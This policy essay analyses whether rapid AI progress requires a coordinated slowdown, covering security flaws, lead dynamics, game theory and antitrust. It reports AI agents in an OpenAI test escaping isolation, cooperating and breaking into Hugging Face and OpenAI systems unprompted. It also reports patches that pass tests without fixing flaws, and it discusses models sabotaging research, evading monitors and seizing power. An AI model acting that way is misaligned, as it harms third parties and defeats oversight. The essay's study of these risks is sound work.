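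The order in which threats and protective tools arrive is central to Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They argue that when AI is advancing rapidly, a small difference in timing can mean a large difference in capability, so speeding up a protective tool by even a few months could put it ahead of the threat it counters. Developers could prepare by collecting training data for protective uses, reserving computing power for them, and removing obstacles to their adoption.

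A company or charity can often speed up work on a helpful tool alone, while delaying a harmful use of AI may require wide agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this could bring some tools forward by only weeks or months, and others by many months or even years. In the vaccine example, even if AI completed the research instantly, the vaccine would arrive only when the pathogen did, because making and distributing it takes a year. To be ready earlier, the defenders would have to build factories and plan distribution before they knew which vaccine they needed.

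### Software flaws as a test case

Defenders should be able to keep up most easily in computer security, where a fix is code and doesn't have to be manufactured. Chan and colleagues think threats and defences there could both move at the speed of AI, though they note that organisations' own procedures may slow the defenders.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an early test. Since April 2026, it has given companies and open-source projects access to the Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and had found over 29,000 possible flaws by early October, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of them. Anthropic said the bottleneck was human capacity to validate the findings.

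A month later, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger and counted 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes, about one for every 800 findings.

Those totals make the repair rate look worse than it is, because most findings had not yet reached the software's maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine) reports that maintainers had been told of a further 4,866 flaws. On that basis, they had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the count covers only open-source software, so it excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix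 quietly.

Some findings also don't need fixing. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. There is also little sign of harm so far. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers were known to have exploited only two.

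AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than their repair. One reason is that an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a repair has to close every way in without breaking anything else. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model to repair six serious flaws, and few of the repairs met that standard. Some passed the available tests without removing the underlying cause, and others subtly changed how the program behaved.

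Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. But somebody still has to decide whether a repair is good enough to install in software that millions of people use. Maintainers could save time by letting AI make that decision, at the risk of installing repairs that look right but don't work.

### Fewer chances to learn from small failures

Engineers often make a technology safe by studying its early failures while they are still small. Ord warns that if AI research speeds up, each new model could be so much more capable than the last that society never experiences the problems that models of intermediate capability would have caused.

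Suppose a company releases a model every three months. At today's pace, it releases 40 models over ten years of progress, and each one gives people a chance to notice something wrong. If progress were ten times faster, the same progress would take one year and the company would release only four models, each two and a half years of today's progress ahead of the last. Some dangerous abilities could then go from negligible to severe from one model to the next.

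A company could avoid the large jumps by releasing models more often. To keep the steps as small as they are now, it would have to release one about every nine days. Nine days is enough to run automated tests, but users often need months to discover how a system fails, and investigators then need time to find out why. Smaller steps therefore help only if people have time to study each one.

An incident at OpenAI shows how long this can take. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 AI agents were working on the tests and were also supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around those limits, cooperated, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts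 AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their test problems. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. No person had told them to do any of this.

An OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover the intrusion, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published it on August 26.

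Three months passed between the first signs and the published findings. If progress were ten times faster, those months would hold two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the findings would describe models long out of date. OpenAI also had to slow down to act on what it learned. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and, when it published the report, was still holding back its largest planned run.

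The incident is weaker evidence that rapid progress causes such failures, because a more careful company might have prevented the intrusion at the same pace of research. OpenAI had monitoring tools it had not applied to these tests, and it ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and it was a useful one because the damage was limited and the company had time to respond.

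### Research that people no longer follow

As AI takes over research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may eventually lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues warn that an AI system with harmful goals could then "poison" the development of its successors. Ord also raises the possibility of one such system corrupting every later one.

Automation would cause much of this danger even without an explosion, but speed increases it in two ways. First, the volume of work grows faster than the number of people who can check it. At Anthropic, people read about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that automated monitors flag. If AI activity grew tenfold with the same number of readers, they would read about one in 20,000.

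Second, a hidden fault can pass through more generations of models before anyone finds it. Suppose people take a year to discover that a model has been subtly sabotaging research. If each model takes three months to build its successor, the fault could have reached four generations. If each takes one month, it could have reached twelve, and the developer would have to go back through many more models to find one it could trust.

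There are already more AI incidents than people can easily investigate. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm in the outside world, but examining 20,000 cases at an hour each would take ten people a year.

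In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* proposed that developers continue to understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after AI takes over the work. It also proposed that they quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. Understanding the details takes people time, so a developer that follows this advice accepts some limit on its speed.

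AI monitors could relax that limit. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants the most serious cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

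This is good evidence that AI can catch some misconduct faster than people can. But OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident the company already understood, which is easier than recognising something new. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. Making both the monitor and the system it monitors faster does not help if they have the same blind spots.

### Leads that become decisive

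A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. In the growth model's worked example, software quality initially doubles every 4.5 months, so a rival 4.5 months behind gets half as much capability as the leader from the same chips. At ten times that pace, quality doubles about every two weeks, so the same lag covers ten doublings and the leader gets about 1,000 times as much capability as the rival.

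Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack the leader while they still could. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example. A country that developed truly effective missile defences could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might feel pressure to strike before the defences were ready.

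Checks on power within a country could weaken too. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would remove this check. They also think people could use AI to seize power before AI systems could seize it themselves, since a president or company chief already has power to build on. A slower transition would give legislatures more time to set limits on automated forces before anyone has them.

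Leads may not last, because rivals copy one another. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. How much copying limits a lead depends on whether AI speeds up copying as much as invention. If AI progress became ten times as fast but copying still took four months, followers would be behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace. If copying also became ten times as fast, they would catch up in 12 days, and the gap in capability would be no larger than it is today.

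A lead in hacking or persuasion could disturb the balance of power much sooner than a lead in drone design, which would matter only once factories had built the drones.

### Many permanent decisions at once

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it greatly affects how well the present and future go. Their list includes AI takeover, new weapons, extreme concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. It also includes chances to do good, such as sharing great wealth widely or using AI to improve public reasoning. They also expect challenges that nobody has yet imagined.

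Suppose an ordinary century would bring 50 decisions of this importance, so that a government faced one every two years. If the century's progress took a decade, the government would face five a year, each of which might deserve a national debate.

Many of the decisions also affect one another. Better surveillance could help the police find someone planning a biological attack, but it could also help a dictator find dissidents. Legal rights for AI systems might prevent great cruelty, if those systems can suffer. These rights could also reduce the systems' incentive to deceive people, or make it easier for them to take control. A government that rushed through these questions one at a time could easily solve one problem in a way that made another worse.

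Later governments may be unable to correct mistakes. The last significant international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, and AI could make some decisions even more durable. A regime could copy its values into the AI systems that run the state, and those systems would never age or change those values. Countries might also use AI to make commitments that they could not escape, even if all of them later regretted it.

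Much of this is speculative, and some of the challenges may never arise. Rapid growth could also make people more careful. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies invest more in safety and fight fewer wars, and they argue that countries have more to gain from cooperating when there is so much wealth to share. They still expect the technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years. To prevent the worst of those dangers, the extra wealth would have to change how people behave before they arrived.

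### Will AI help governments keep up?

The main counter-argument is that AI will also speed up defence and government. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect AI to help people forecast dangers, negotiate agreements and check that others are keeping them. It could also automate AI safety research. If these uses advance as quickly as the threats, progress at ten times today's pace may be no harder to manage than progress is now.

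This is most plausible for work that consists mainly of thinking. In the earlier example, a rule takes 18 months to make. Suppose six of those months go on analysis and drafting, and twelve on consultation, hearings and votes. If AI did the analysis and drafting instantly, the rule would still take a year, and at a tenfold pace that year would contain ten years of progress. To keep up as well as it does today, the government would have to finish the whole process in under eight weeks. It could do that by shortening the consultation or giving officials emergency powers, but either would weaken the public's control over the result.

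Governments may also be slow to use AI's help. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models. Procurement rules can be fixed, but getting leaders to take good advice may be harder, since they already choose many advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology.

Some people take the counter-argument further and argue that, for now, people should work only on making AI trustworthy. If superintelligent AI turns out to have harmful goals, they say, nothing else will matter, and if it turns out to be trustworthy, it can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait, but not those that arrive before AI can solve them, or those where the best chance to act comes early. The table applies this test to some of their examples.

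| Task or problem | Can it wait for more capable AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Yes | AI would soon do far more than the early searchers could |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late, though a few people should build expertise now |
| Settling other star systems | Yes, if countries agree to wait | A temporary ban would leave time to consult more capable AI |
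| Attempts to seize power | No | They could succeed with AI of intermediate ability |
| Manipulation of public opinion | No | AI may be able to persuade people before it can help govern persuasion |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting lasting precedents now |
| New institutions and treaties | No | People may need years to negotiate them, even with AI's help |

Early work can also affect what AI help is available during an intelligence explosion. Officials could approve secure AI systems for government use before a crisis. Developers could decide now whether an AI adviser should challenge a politician's assumptions or help the politician pursue narrow self-interest. Getting such a system even a few months earlier could provide an enormous amount of useful work during an explosion, when it would matter most.

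Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Before the outcome is clear, a country might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share, and no AI system can recreate the uncertainty that made the agreement attractive to both.

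## Why would slowing down take coordination?

A developer that thinks fast progress is dangerous may still keep going, because it would lose business and influence by slowing down, while its rivals' systems would stay as dangerous as before. The fourth premise is that no company or country can safely slow down alone. Whether that is true depends on how much danger each developer adds by racing, what it expects its rivals to do, and how far ahead it is.

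### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers each choose whether to race or slow down. They compete for 100 points, which stand for profit and influence. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. There is no risk of catastrophe if both slow down, but racing creates one. Each developer would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, so every percentage point of risk lowers both expected scores by one point.

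In a low-danger world, the risk is 10% if one developer races and 15% if both do. In a high-danger world, it is 40% if one races and 60% if both do. The table shows one developer's expected score.

| Developer's choice | Low danger, rival slows | Low danger, rival races | High danger, rival slows | High danger, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 50 | 10 | 50 | −20 |
| Race | 70 | 35 | 40 | −10 |

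Racing always wins a developer 30 more points of the prize, so its choice depends on how much risk its own racing adds. In the low-danger world, racing adds 10 points of risk if the rival slows down and 5 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and score 35 each, although they would each score 50 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain 20 points by breaking it. A penalty of more than 25 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does.

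In the high-danger world, a developer that races against a slow rival adds 40 points of risk, which outweighs what it gains. If the rival is already racing, the developer adds only 20 points, because the rival has already created most of the danger. Each developer therefore prefers to do what the other does, which game theorists call an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Developers will slow down without the threat of a penalty, but only if each is more than 50% confident that the other will slow down too.

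The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will slow down. If it has four rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

Coordination would be unnecessary if each racer added a lot of danger. If two racers raised the risk to 80% instead of 60%, each developer would do better to slow down even while its rival raced. The need for coordination therefore depends partly on the assumption that one reckless developer is enough to endanger everyone.

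Alarming evidence can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but only if the developers share the alarm. A developer that sees little danger will race regardless, and a worried rival that knows this will race too. Developers may also ignore harm to other people. If they count only a quarter of the damage, they will treat risks of 40% and 60% like risks of 10% and 15%, which puts them back in the prisoner's dilemma. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that most of the harm would fall on people who are not party to any transaction with the companies.

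### How much time a lead can buy

A developer that is ahead can slow down alone until a rival catches up. Let L be its lead, which is the number of months the rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose the leader drops to a fraction s of full speed while the rival continues at full speed. Each month the rival makes one month of progress and the leader makes s months, so the gap shrinks by 1 − s. The rival catches up after:

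T = L/(1 − s) months

By then the leader has made sT months of progress instead of T. The delay is T − sT, or (1 − s)T, which equals L. The delay the leader can gain equals its lead, however much it slows down.

If the leader is six months ahead and slows to half speed, a rival at full speed catches up after 12 months. The leader has made six months of progress in that year, so the frontier is six months behind where it would have been without the slowdown. The rival needs 24 months to catch up if the leader slows to three-quarters speed, and six if the leader stops completely, but the delay is six months in every case. After that, the rival sets the pace. A leader that wants to keep a two-month lead can delay the frontier by only four months.

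Amodei made the same point about countries in September 2026. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises him as saying that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In November, he wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, one American company acting alone could delay AI development by a few months at most, and all of them together could delay it by 6 to 12 months. A longer delay would require China to slow down as well.

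The available time also shrinks as progress accelerates. If both countries speed up tenfold and the gap in capability stays the same, a six-month lead shrinks to about 18 days.

### How secure is the American lead?

Other estimates of the lead are close to Amodei's. In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). According to a forum discussion, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 23 with a score of 162 on Epoch AI's capability index, exactly six months after an American model first exceeded that score.

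Chan and colleagues cite an even shorter lag, four months, for open models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall an open model after releasing it, so even if every major company slowed down, other people could keep building on models that were already public.

All these figures describe the gap while American companies move at full speed. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters for pacing is how the gap would change if those companies slowed down. Chinese developers have their own chips, talent and data, but they also gain from smuggled chips, espionage and help from American models. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

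The lead formula can account for a follower that relies on the leader's progress. Suppose a share d of the follower's speed comes from that progress and falls in proportion to the leader's speed, s. The follower then moves at 1 − d + ds, and the gap closes by (1 − d)(1 − s) each month. The delay the leader can gain before the follower catches up rises from L, its lead in months, to L/(1 − d). If half of the follower's speed depends on the leader, a leader that is six months ahead and drops to half speed stays in front for 24 months and gains a year's delay.

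*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to argue for starting the slowdown with American companies. If those companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* extends the argument to open models, but its author calls it speculation, and nobody has a reliable estimate of d.

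The extended formula also assumes, too generously, that copying slows down as soon as the leader does. A follower six months behind still has six months of the leader's past work to copy, so it might close most of the gap at its old speed before slowing down. The leader could then stay narrowly ahead by matching the pace the follower can manage without copying.

Theft could end the lead much sooner. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that a state that stole an American company's trained model or research secrets could close much of the gap overnight, and that frontier companies are not on track to prevent such theft. But Parrack thinks the United States can still pace its AI development, because its main advantage, having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, would take years to lose. Even if Chinese models became equally good, the United States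 could run about nine times as many copies of its own.

Parrack also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once the two had equally capable models. If the American company then slowed to half speed, it would still move at 95% of its rival's pace, and a six-month lead would last ten years. So far, though, there is little sign of such an advantage. If American research were already 1.9 times as fast, the lead would have grown by about four and a half months between June and November 2026, but the estimates show no clear growth. Copying may be keeping the gap small. If so, extra compute could lengthen the lead only after security improved.

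For some people, any risk of losing the lead is too great. Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, argues that the United States could always have caught up with Soviet missiles by building more, but a country that fell behind in self-improving AI might never catch up (quoted in Thiessen, 2026, *The AI danger that matters most?*). That could happen if the software feedback loop keeps speeding itself up and followers cannot copy the leader; otherwise, the country could catch up.

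Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions what "leading" means. One country might have the better model while the other has more robots, factories or trained engineers. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats Chinese AI as a weapon that China can control. In the two-developer game, the 80 points for racing alone are worth having only if the winner can control what it builds.

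### What happened when people asked for a slowdown

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called on all developers to pause training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because no company could be confident the others would follow. If so, the developers faced an assurance problem, and a way to check compliance might have helped.

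Amodei suggests a different reason. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach developers much about controlling stronger ones. If other developers agreed, they saw little benefit even in slowing down together, so assurances would have changed nothing. The letter's failure therefore doesn't show how developers behave when they believe the danger is serious.

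By mid-2026, some developers said they would slow down if others did. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Those are the preferences of a player in an assurance game. But the offer committed Anthropic to little, because nobody yet had a way to verify such a pause.

The employees' statement followed in July. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that it helped establish common knowledge of the possible need for coordination. In an assurance game, each player has to be worried and also know that the others are. On July 28, the public list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, so the concern was widespread but uneven. Signing didn't commit their employers to anything.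 The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms, including naivety about China and asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself.

Amodei went further in his essay of September 12, calling for companies and governments to coordinate a slower pace. One reason he gave was that AI's growing role in its own development had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, an acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of such agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously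 wrong.

Amodei's rivals were unusually receptive to a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and signs of agreement from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators. Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA sells the chips, dismissed the risks as overblown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

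President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the concerns a hoax. On September 29, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of those measures limits the speed of AI development. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Congress was divided, and Garekar found in mid-September that its leaders wanted something done but had no firm plans.

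Gold (2026) reports in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that China's position was less hostile to safety measures than Trump's. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could warn each government of accidents in the other country, but it wouldn't slow either down. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that the United States offer a mutual deal and threaten to throttle trade if China refuses.

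The companies kept discussing joint limits through the autumn. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had considered. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on how well models predict text, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

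Companies can evidently slow some of their work alone, without waiting for an agreement. On November 30, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

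The six-week delay probably has little effect on overall progress, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this figure. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland calculates that maintaining this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

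### Antitrust law

American companies that tried to agree on larger delays could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever their benefits, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead warns that a court could find it illegal without considering the reason for it.

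Even a court that considered the reason might reject it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act rests on the premise that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if the defence concerned catastrophic AI risks. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

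The law makes the assurance problem worse, because the features that would let companies trust a pause are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but companies have little assurance that others will pause. Binding commitments, inspections and penalties provide more assurance but carry much more legal risk. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, though one company's failed test would still restrict the others.

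Even public statements of support for a slowdown have led to a lawsuit. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users from Florida and California argue that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google broke antitrust law by publicly agreeing to slow down together. Altman had said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is reasonable for steps each company takes independently, but it doesn't settle whether the companies can legally promise one another to slow down.

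The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on which safety agreements they would accept, and they have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. But guidance wouldn't bind state attorneys general or prevent private lawsuits. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

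### Could anything replace an agreement?

Sacks thinks companies worried about their models should simply slow down. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and pointed out that they could face enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. In the game, the damages a company expects to pay are a penalty for racing, so liability gives it a selfish reason to be careful. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so liability deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. Liability also doesn't extend the company's lead.

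Restraint could spread by example. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, which makes those companies interested in it. This could work well for practices that help with recruitment and barely slow development. Amodei concedes that the method works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this tradeoff isn't worthwhile, because Anthropic encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence while the safety standards it spreads are still far too low.

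The United States could also use part of its lead for safety work, which might delay it only a little. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace with fewer accidents might lose no time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute.

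Whether the lead is long enough depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Lifland thinks the work will take many years. A lead of 6 to 12 months would cover at most the low end of Amodei's range, unless Chinese progress also slowed. Lifland favours an American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

A government mandate would solve more of the problem within the United States. It could bind every company, punish those that raced, and remove the antitrust risk. The government has shown it can act quickly. In June 2026, it used export control law to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. But a mandate would not bind developers in China, so the US lead over China would still limit how long a slowdown could last.

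Governments might instead restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, covertly at first and by physical attack if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In the low-danger game, a developer gains 20 points by racing while its rival slows down. Sabotage that returned the prize to an even split would take 30 points from the racer, so the threat works only if the racer thinks sabotage is more than two-thirds likely to succeed.

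Success at that rate would require good intelligence about rivals and fast decisions. A software explosion could take place inside existing data centres with few outward signs, unlike a missile test, which is visible from space. If a rival needed six weeks to notice and respond, a project moving at ten times today's pace would by then have made more than a year of progress. A state that feared being too late might attack on weak evidence. Bauschard cites a warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the American advantage became permanent. Governments could reduce the danger of such a mistake by telling each other which projects they would tolerate and letting inspectors check, but deterrence was supposed to replace that kind of agreement.

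## What would a coordinated slowdown have to achieve?

Rivals that agreed to slow down would still have to settle what to slow, when to start and when to stop. A badly designed agreement could leave the danger as it was and use up the political support for a better one. Five requirements follow from the way an intelligence explosion would work:

1. The slowdown must come at the stage where extra time is most useful.
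2. It must cover everyone who could reach the frontier.
3. It must restrain software research as well as hardware.
4. It must last until developers meet safety conditions stated in advance.
5. It must end without releasing all the delayed progress at once.

### How much progress would developers give up?

If automation allowed AI to progress at ten times today's pace, but an agreement held it to today's pace, developers would give up 90% of the progress they could have made each year. They would give up half if the possible pace were twice today's, and about 97% if it were 30 times today's.

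The public might not notice the slowdown, since models would keep improving as fast as they do now. Amodei wrote in September that progress "will still seem fast". But developers would know what they were giving up, and the faster they could go without the agreement, the more they would gain by cheating. A company that secretly ran at full speed for five weeks would gain five weeks on its rivals if full speed were twice the permitted speed, and 45 weeks if it were ten times the permitted speed.

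An agreement could also allow some acceleration. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. From the plan's publication in July 2026, developers would take about 14 years to make progress they could have made in about four, averaging less than a third of full speed. Plan A also severely limits robot production, yet in its economic model the average person's real wealth still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. If that projection is even roughly right, the economy would grow faster than it ever has, even under a drastic slowdown.

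### What would the time be for?

Much of the work would be alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and monitoring, which catches the systems when they don't. Anthropic's delay to its next training run gives some idea of what this work involves. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that part of the delay is for protecting the new model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 others are now following.

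Developers could also use a shared slowdown to make safer choices that reduce performance. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might agree to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, or to stop models from reasoning at length in ways people cannot interpret. In a race, a company that took either step alone would fall behind.

Defences against misuse take time to put in place, both inside and outside AI companies. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Chan and colleagues recommend funding better medical countermeasures against biological attacks. These would still take time to manufacture and distribute.

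The public and its representatives also have decisions to make. In June 2026, Amodei worried that even governments' early steps were at least a year behind AI. During an explosion, new rules would fall much further behind. Chan and colleagues add that safeguards against governments misusing AI, such as requiring government AI systems to obey the law, can also take years to establish.

The last use is economic adjustment. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists measures Amodei has proposed, including better data on job losses, wage insurance, tax incentives for companies that keep their staff, and possibly a universal basic income. Some of these would need new agencies or taxes, so a government that waited for mass unemployment before designing them would be too late to help the first people who lost their jobs.

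A slowdown at the frontier would do less for workers and computer security than for alignment, because employers could keep adopting existing models and criminals could keep using them. But AI systems would at least change slowly enough for people to learn what the systems could do and adapt.

### Would an extra year or two be enough?

Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk holds only if developers use that time for alignment and have models worth studying. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

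The Hugging Face incident supports this argument because it exposed ways that agents cooperate and escape monitoring that nobody could have observed in the models of 2023. But the argument applies only to research that needs capable models. During a slowdown in 2023, legislators could have written laws and diplomats could have begun negotiating, although neither would have made much progress in the six months proposed in the open letter.

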